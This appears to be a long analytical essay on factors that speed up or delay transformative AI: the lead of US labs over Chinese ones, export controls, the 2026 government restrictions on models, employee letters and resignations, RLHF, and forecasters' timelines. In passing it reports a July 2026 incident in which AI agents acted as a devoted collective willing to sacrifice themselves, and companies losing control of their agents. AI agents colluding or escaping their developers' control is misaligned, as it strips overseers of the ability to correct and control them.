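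The next year or so may help to settle this. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. The gap should grow towards 13 months if the Institute for Progress is right and the defences hold, but should hardly change if Beren is right. Washington is restricting compute at the same time, which makes it harder to tell which of them is right. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

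### Uncertain chip counts and release dates

Nobody knows exactly how much compute Chinese labs have. In one case, smugglers relabeled top Nvidia AI chips with an invented brand, and their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. In 2026, Chinese firms also bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just under the limits in the export rules. If Chinese labs have twice as much compute as the estimate assumes, the ratio is eight instead of 16, and the institute's method gives a lead of about ten months instead of 13.

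Renting servers abroad gives Chinese companies more access to restricted AI chips than any other channel. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model. Enforcement has worked where governments have tried it. When the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

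The observed seven-month gap is also uncertain, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. If compute alone would give a 13-month lead, a true lead of nine months would leave only four months for distillation to explain.

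Releases also come in jumps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Estimates usually give the first, so they understate the time the follower will need if it is slowing down.

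Most other measures also put the lead at around half a year. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The main exception is a Stanford report that puts the performance gap at 2.7%. According to The Next Web (2026), the best American model scored 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard and the best Chinese one scored 1,464. The 2.7% seems to be the difference between these scores as a share of the lower one. That percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On the usual reading of Arena scores, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but people's preferences between chatbot answers are a poor guide to which model could do AI research.

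### Have export controls changed the date?

Export controls have almost certainly delayed Chinese AI. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, made this argument in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, although he thought US officials had repeatedly closed loopholes too late. The controls may not have delayed transformative AI, because its date depends on whoever develops it first, and American companies have developed every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023.

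The export controls on chips may even have brought transformative AI slightly closer. American companies are short of chips, so they buy many of those that Nvidia can't sell to China. Suppose American labs would have a fifth less compute if Chinese companies could buy freely. By the same formula as before, and with methods improving by a factor of 2.6 to 10 a year, the controls would have brought every American milestone forward by three to five weeks. The effect could be smaller, because chipmakers might have expanded faster with Chinese customers.

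A larger lead over China could also affect the date by making the US government more willing to slow its own companies down. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But it is unclear whether any lead would be large enough. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who said they would be more comfortable with a slowdown if the United States were further ahead, but none of them could say how far ahead it would need to be.

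The chip export controls on China show that governments could delay transformative AI if they wanted to. Because so few companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them, a handful of governments could restrict everyone's compute, not just China's.

### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could take a model off the market overnight. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. According to DW, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

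The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The government had not published the order's text, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reconstructed it from Anthropic's description. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both companies within weeks. It cites two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

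The order probably had almost no effect on the date. Anthropic lost some sales, and its foreign researchers lost access to its best models. If those models made research 20% faster than older models did, each of these researchers lost at most three days' progress. A similar order that lasted a year and covered all staff would matter more, because it would cut researchers off from several generations of models.

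### Review before release

The June order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit new models for voluntary security checks. The administration has since made these checks more formal. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release and keeps the details secret, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the process a *de facto* licensing system.

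If companies can use the model during those 30 days, the review delays customers' access but hardly affects research. But The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relies on an Axios report based on three sources, says the review also limits employees' use of the model. That would make it a stricter version of Anthropic's own 14-day rule. Under the assumptions used for that rule, keeping a new model from all researchers for 30 days would delay progress by five to 15 days. The review doesn't slow developers of open models, who are exempt.

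Officials and journalists disagree about how voluntary companies' cooperation is. A White House official told CNBC that companies decide when to release their models, and denied that the government approves or rejects releases (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, occasionally slows unreleased ones. He does not name his sources. Both accounts could be accurate if companies nearly always comply with requests they are legally free to refuse, as they have good reason to do after what happened to Anthropic in June.

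### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA has also tried to influence what companies research before they have a model to release. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their AI systems were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did.

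HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that would let small, clearly defined teams continue the research in close coordination with the agency. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

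Pausing this research would do little to delay transformative AI, because the people and chips involved could move to other capability research, as most of the compute did during OpenAI's August pause. The request is more important as a precedent, because a government that can ask companies to stop one kind of research could also ask them to stop using AI to automate AI research, which would affect the date far more.

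The episode also shows how much officials depend on the companies for information. The NSA learned about the progress because the companies reported it. A company that expected to lose months of work might be slower to report a result, especially if it thought its rivals would keep quiet.

### Policies that speed AI up

American policy has mostly been to speed up AI development. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, and Vice President Vance told a meeting in Paris that the future of AI would be won "by building" (Tom's Hardware, *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, 2026). Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", in effect rejected any general slowdown. When he announced it, he said that the country was in a fast-paced competition "whether we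 like it or not", according to Time.

On the day the White House published the plan, Trump also signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an order that aimed to shorten environmental reviews and open federal land to data centres. If faster permits brought all new data centres into service three months early, milestones would arrive only one to two months sooner, because methods would still advance on their original schedule. If chips are scarcer than sites, faster permits would not bring milestones forward at all.

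The usual argument for going faster is that China will not wait. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. 80,000 Hours points out that he nevertheless pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. In January 2026 the government approved the sale to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. That decision was strange if every month counted, because more chips would help Chinese developers catch up.

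Qian thinks the fear of losing to China depends more on impressions than on evidence about frontier models. People often cite China's electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but developers can't do much with it without enough advanced chips. As for talent, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She makes a good case that neither factor would let China overtake the United States during a short slowdown, although officials planning for decades may reasonably care about both.

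### China's response

Beijing has given up some speed in AI development to depend less on foreign chips. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off, in order to protect its own chip industry. If the companies obeyed, Beijing's own decision has slowed Chinese AI in the short run. DeepSeek has been moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Huawei is China's leading chip designer, but it is still short of memory, and only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 used memory made in China.

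The Chinese government also encourages distillation, mainly because it makes AI cheaper to use in manufacturing, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). When US officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. The US government announced further limits on chips on 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and President Xi Jinping expected to meet.

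China's national programmes put much of their emphasis on using AI rather than on being first to build the most capable model. Brookings says the "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. Such a policy could help AI transform China's economy sooner, even if Chinese models stay half a year behind the leading ones. Chinese officials have also warned that AI threatens security and governance. These warnings need not mean that China will slow development, since the US government has shared such concerns and still wanted its own developers to go faster.

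### The law in December 2026

No country's law yet sets the pace of AI development. The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so the Commission has much more power over releases than over training.

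Losing European customers would slow a developer only by reducing its income. If that left it with a fifth less compute, it would reach its milestones three to five weeks later. The prospect of losing those customers may matter more, because it gives a company that plans to sell in Europe a reason to build in safety measures from the start.

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which Congress has passed:

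- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would let it directly control the pace of development. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, well over a year after AI replaces teams of the best human researchers in the AI Futures Project's median forecast. If that forecast is even roughly right, these measures would start too late to slow development during the period that most worries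 the act's supporters.

Several states have acted sooner. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe laws in California and New York that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors. These laws give outsiders more information about frontier models, but they don't limit the models' size or how quickly companies can develop them. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden state rules on disclosure, testing and incident reports. After strong criticism, it promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

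### Do governments only follow events?

One objection is that governments have mostly reacted to companies. The Trump administration began to consider vetting models in May 2026, after Anthropic had built Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns. It restricted rented chips after a scandal involving Nvidia. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August members of Congress were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". On this view, the technology and the companies set the date, and officials respond too late to change it.

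Companies and events have largely determined when governments acted, but they left officials a wide choice of what to do. The administration that revoked Biden's safety order in January 2025 took Anthropic's newest models off the market 17 months later. Since the same people went from one policy to nearly its opposite in so short a time, circumstances probably didn't dictate either of them.

Not regulating is also a decision, as people often reply to the objection, and a government that leaves training unrestricted is partly responsible for how fast it goes. But inaction changed the date only if the government had a realistic alternative that would have moved it. Keeping Biden's order would not have changed which models the companies trained, since it mainly required frontier developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests to the government.

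By the summer of 2026, stronger government action was conceivable. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the government in an open letter to "deliberately pace" AI development, and officials had shown in June that they could act within a day. A one-year freeze on the size of American training runs would have delayed later American milestones by five to eight months, if methods had kept improving by a factor of two to ten each year. That delay is about as long as the American lead over China, and far longer than any delay from the release restrictions Washington did impose.

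## How safety researchers speed up or slow down AI development

Safety researchers can try to influence company and government decisions about AI development. They can also speed up development by accident, if a method that makes models safer also makes them easier to sell. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a letter about slowing AI down. In September, researchers resigned in public, and a few days later the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress. The employees may have changed their bosses' minds, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

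### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is a statement of a few sentences, published on 28 July 2026. Its signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They say society might need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development.

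Employees at the biggest AI companies asked the US government only for preparations for a possible slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) incorrectly reported that they wanted the government to slow AI down. Even if the government had agreed to their request immediately, the date of transformative AI would not have changed until someone used the tools those preparations produced.

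An early version of the letter had 1,171 signers, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. Most of them can't have been safety researchers. The 2025 count of the safety workforce included only 85 technical staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, and even five times as many would be a minority of the signers. Of the first 20 signers listed, ten are co-founders, chief scientists or other chief officers. Only four have job titles that mention safety, alignment, resilience or interpretability (the study of how models work inside).

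Amodei signed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it. Executives and senior scientists were largely asking the government to solve a problem that none of their companies could solve alone, so employees were not forcing a slowdown on unwilling executives.

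The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the July incident, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to the letter. But OpenAI had begun restricting its models right after the incident, and it gave other reasons for its August pause.

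The letter did affect policy research. The Institute for Progress responded to it with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so most of their proposals are preparations that would be useful either way.

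John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the letter to help create common knowledge. An executive who privately favours slowing down may not know whether rivals feel the same, or whether those rivals know that others do. A public list of signers removes that doubt. If this was the letter's main effect, the few dozen most senior signers mattered much more than the other thousand.

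### The resignations

On 8 September, six weeks after the letter, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Nolan reports that two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his essay calling for pacing. Altman agreed the same day, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

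Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and was not a safety researcher. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around 28 August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that he had meant to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more immediately. He published his account on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay.

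Amodei had wanted slower progress for months, so the sequence may not be cause and effect. Early in the year he said at Davos that AI was advancing too fast and called for regulation to make the leading companies slow down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, endorsed slowing down on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. In his essay, Amodei gives AI's growing role in AI research and the July incident as his reasons and mentions no resignation. An executive might not admit to being influenced by a former employee, but these reasons fit what he had been saying all year.

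He was also under pressure from Congress. On 2 September the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) told him that his answers about incidents involving Anthropic's models were insufficient and that the company had failed to release the requested logs. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public. It had filed confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October. The sale gave the company a reason to look responsible, but a promise to slow down could also put investors off, so the sale doesn't clearly explain the essay.

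The July incident explains more than anything else, because it came before the letter, the pauses, the questions from Congress and the resignations. According to The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon himself wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more viable. Without Coxon, Amodei would probably still have called for pacing, perhaps some weeks later. The uproar may have affected when Amodei published and made it easier for Altman to agree at once.

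Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* links the size of that uproar to a summer of news about companies losing control of their agents, and to public anger about data centres. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests against data centres in July. The size of the uproar had little to do with Coxon's seniority or with a new argument. Fortune (2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days. It gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's nearly identical post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, although Leike was much better known in the field. It gives about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

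Coxon's departure directly delayed a milestone five years away by only about 20 minutes, according to the estimate for a single capability researcher who quits. His influence on others may have had a much larger effect. Anthropic's later decision to postpone pretraining probably delays the company by 17 to 42 days. If his resignation raised the chance of that decision by 4 to 10 percentage points, it caused an expected delay of 1.7 days, which adds as much safety work as an average researcher does in five years. This assumes that Anthropic was far enough ahead for its delay to hold up the whole field, which nobody outside the company can confirm.

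### Outside evaluators

Benton's move from Anthropic to METR changed his position but not the number of safety researchers. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports his argument that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public ever knowing. He wanted companies to disclose near-misses and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that the companies meet minimum safety standards.

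The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have a similar job. They would check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks and names METR as an organisation that could do this work. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too.

Evaluators could delay transformative AI by making an agreement between companies credible. Suppose two companies would each rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone. Neither will slow down unless it can check that the other is doing the same. If evaluators inside both companies would report a breach within days, each can agree to slow down for as long as the other does. A company with a three-month lead that pauses alone for six months delays the field by only three months,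 but if its rival also paused and evaluators confirmed it, the delay would be six months.

METR's influence is easier to trace than the resignations' influence. Amodei links to METR's 26 August investigation when he describes the agents in the July incident as a fanatically devoted collective. OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, so he would have known the basic facts without METR. But the agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group is part of what alarmed him.

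METR's October finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. The finding may not have changed the actual date, but news that AI is speeding up could do so by leading a government to restrict AI or a rival company to spend more on it.

METR had 31 people in the 2025 count, less than 3% of the safety workforce. Doubling its staff would help it examine more companies, but its influence depends on access that those companies can restrict.

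### Training from human feedback

The best-known case of safety research speeding AI up is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two of a model's answers and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), and the probability that a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is modelled as

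$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores. This lets them teach a goal that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a rule.

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and Leike saw the method as a first step towards making more capable systems do what people want.

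Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned out to be commercially valuable. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Applying RLHF to a model as large as GPT-3 took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off the present boom in AI spending.

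Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed AI up, so he expected their accidental contributions to be a small part of total progress. Holding RLHF back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more suddenly. He thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study the harder cases where it fails, such as tasks that people can't judge well.

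Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because their makers couldn't stop them from saying offensive things, and he thought imitation alone would have made that problem much harder to fix. The dispute is about whether ChatGPT would have been about as successful without RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues' results give each of them some support. People preferred models trained only by imitation to plain GPT-3, and they liked models that also had RLHF even more. So imitation alone would have produced a chatbot better than GPT-3 but worse than ChatGPT. We can only guess whether that chatbot would have attracted enough customers to start a boom, because preference scores don't measure that.

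A rough calculation puts a limit on how much RLHF sped up AI. Suppose RLHF brought the boom forward by six months and companies' budgets have been six months ahead ever since. At the trend growth of 3.4-fold a year, today's budgets would be about 1.8 times what they would have been otherwise. If methods improve by a factor of two to ten a year regardless of budgets, later milestones come two to three months sooner. That is probably longer than the delay from any company pause in 2026, and a handful of people developed RLHF.

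Christiano's argument that others would have invented RLHF is persuasive for a period of several years but weaker for six months. It also applies to ideas that slow AI down. If someone else would soon have invented RLHF, then another employee might soon have made Coxon's argument, and neither case shows that an individual had much lasting influence.

### Safety research that overlaps with capability research

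RLHF could be an exception, or much of safety research could have the same side effect. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks meant to measure safety actually measure general capability. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests to account for as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about three quarters. They then measured how closely models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

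Many safety benchmarks ranked models in a similar order to tests of general capability. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the correlation with capability was about 0.8 for both ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report progress on these safety tests just by training a larger model, which is what the paper's title refers to. However, scores on tests of social bias were barely correlated with capability, and more capable models were clearly more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

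The models in the study are now far behind the frontier, but its main recommendation has influenced later work. Ren and several colleagues later built MASK (2025), a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A safety researcher who improves a model's score on that kind of test is less likely to be doing capability research labeled as safety research.

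The correlations show that capability research raises many safety scores. They don't show that safety research makes models more capable, though it probably does when a safety team tries to improve scores on a test that mostly measures capability.

Even if all 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count were in effect doing average capability research, they would have a limited effect on the pace of AI development. Under the same assumptions as for researchers who change jobs, their extra labour would bring a milestone five years away forward by about nine days if there are 30,000 capability researchers, or by a little under three months if there are only 3,000. The real overlap between safety and capability research is surely much smaller, so safety researchers as a group can't speed AI up much through ordinary work. A larger effect would have to come from an unusually useful idea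 such as RLHF, or from safety researchers starting or staffing a company.

### Founding and staffing the companies

People worried about AI risk helped to start several of the leading developers. Shane Legg had written about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017 because it wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety. Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds AI safety research, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

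Anthropic may have sped AI up by competing with OpenAI and Google for customers, staff and investment. It has also made pauses by its rivals less effective, because the leading company now has a competitor closer behind it. If OpenAI is six months ahead of Google but only one month ahead of Anthropic, a six-month pause by OpenAI delays the field by one month instead of the six months it would have without Anthropic.

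On the other hand, Anthropic has paused some of its own work, hired many safety researchers and called for pacing, and other companies listen to it. If its founders hadn't started it, they might have stayed at OpenAI, where they had helped to build GPT-3, and built its successors. On balance, Anthropic has probably brought the date forward, because it has spent five years building frontier models and delayed them by only a few weeks or months. How far it has moved the date depends on what its founders and investors would have done instead.

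According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe they must build transformative AI first because nobody else will act responsibly. The belief isn't absurd, but every developer that holds it gives the others a reason to hurry.

Safety programmes also send people to these companies. The most useful placement figures come from the MATS research fellowship. In a survey of its alumni published in 2024, 1.4% of respondents worked on AI capabilities, while nearly four fifths worked on alignment, in an organisation or independently. Alumni who had moved to capability work may have been less willing to answer, and the survey counts a safety job at a frontier developer as safety work even if the results also improve the developer's products. But if the true share were five times as high, the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing fellowships in 2026 would include at most about 175 future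 capability researchers. Even if only 3,000 people now work on frontier capabilities, these additional researchers would bring forward a milestone five years away by less than a month.

In the 2022 debate about buying time, Orpheus16 and colleagues warned that safety-minded people who join AI companies may advance capabilities. Rohin Shah replied that the evidence for this concerned capabilities jobs, and that he expected most of the experts behind it to approve of joining a safety or governance team.

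A company's reputation for safety can also attract capability researchers. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, according to The Standard's *They're playing with our lives* (2026). His move didn't change the total number of capability researchers. Such a reputation speeds up the field only if it attracts people who would otherwise have refused to build frontier AI.

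### When an unsolved safety problem delays a release

Safety research can also speed up AI development by solving a problem that a company is waiting on. Anthropic is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. If more researchers worked on detection, Anthropic could release those models and earn the money for its next training run sooner.

The number of safety staff can also affect how long training is paused. Suppose a company won't resume a training run until it has fixed all the security problems it knows about, which takes its present staff six weeks. With twice as many people it might take three, and training would resume three weeks earlier. A larger safety workforce would then bring forward the date of transformative AI, with the largest effect at the most careful companies. If the company would have continued training without the fixes,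 the extra people would make its models safer but leave the date unchanged.

Losing those three weeks matters little to people who favour delay as a way to get safety work done, since the work got done. The danger is that a company solves the problem holding up a release, then releases the model with a worse problem unsolved, as may have happened with OpenAI's Astra. Judging from 2026, companies wait for solutions to hacking, escapes and misuse, which can harm customers and lead to lawsuits, but they don't reliably wait until they understand what a model is trying to do.

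Executives also see alignment as a way to make better products. Nolan reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic say safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, even though their failures can be more serious. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably lets customers give it longer tasks with less supervision, so it may increase revenue as much as many improvements in capability do.

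### Would more researchers have more influence?

Most of the cases depend on someone's position. Christiano worked at OpenAI when it was ready to try his method on large models, METR had access to companies' systems, and people who run AI companies signed the letter. Coxon had no senior position, but his post would have meant much less if he had never worked at a frontier developer.

The number of safety-minded employees could still matter if each has a small chance of changing an important decision. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 each year. With 100 such employees, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 10%. With 1,000, it is 63%. On this argument, doubling the number of safety-minded people inside the companies would be a reasonable way to gain influence, even though nobody could know in advance which of them would have it.

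The calculation assumes that their chances are independent, but the resignations suggest they aren't. Sharma's warning in February had little effect, while Coxon's in September had an enormous one, mostly because of what happened in between. Before the July incident, ten more resignations might have achieved almost nothing. Afterwards, one resignation was enough to get the world's attention, and a second added less.

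Having more people speak publicly about AI risk can also do harm. Shah predicted in 2022 that the most widely shared demonstration of an AI failure would dominate the debate without being the most accurate one. Something similar happened with Coxon's post, which said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct, but Hubinger's own estimate covered the next ten years and was only one person's view. In the same 2022 discussion, Shah also expected people to take AI risk much more seriously as AI became more tangible to them, with outreach as only one of several causes.

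If he was right, much of the change in 2026 would have happened with a safety workforce of almost any size. A larger workforce would have been more useful for deciding how to use the attention. When company leaders said in September that they were willing to slow down, they had no agreed limits on progress to sign and no established way to check that rivals were keeping to them.

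## What forecasters expect and what they assume about policy

The heads of the leading AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026. Two months later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for very capable AI one to three years earlier. The group knew about these calls, but it forecasts how quickly AI would advance if nobody deliberately slowed it down.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

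The group became well known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 at the time, and his co-writers had later medians. They kept the scenario in 2027 partly because he still thought it was the most likely year.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because AI speeds up research less in the new model before it can do all the coding. This correction mattered more than any new evidence about AI. Press coverage gave a different impression. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo attributed the change to AI advancing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

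By April 2026 the group was moving its dates earlier again. The milestone was an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons:

- METR had revised its measurements of time horizons, and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.
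- Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.
- Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release.

The August update changed the methods more than the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added one estimate based on AI companies' revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, guessed that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

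$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives May 2028. The other methods gave similar dates, which made the three somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo's own guesses went into all of them.

The forecast dates moved sharply in November, after METR reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Lifland and colleagues now all expected a superhuman AI researcher, one that makes even the best human AI researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report influenced them more than any other source. They checked it against several simple extrapolations, including one of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

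| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less credit for AI's early help with research |
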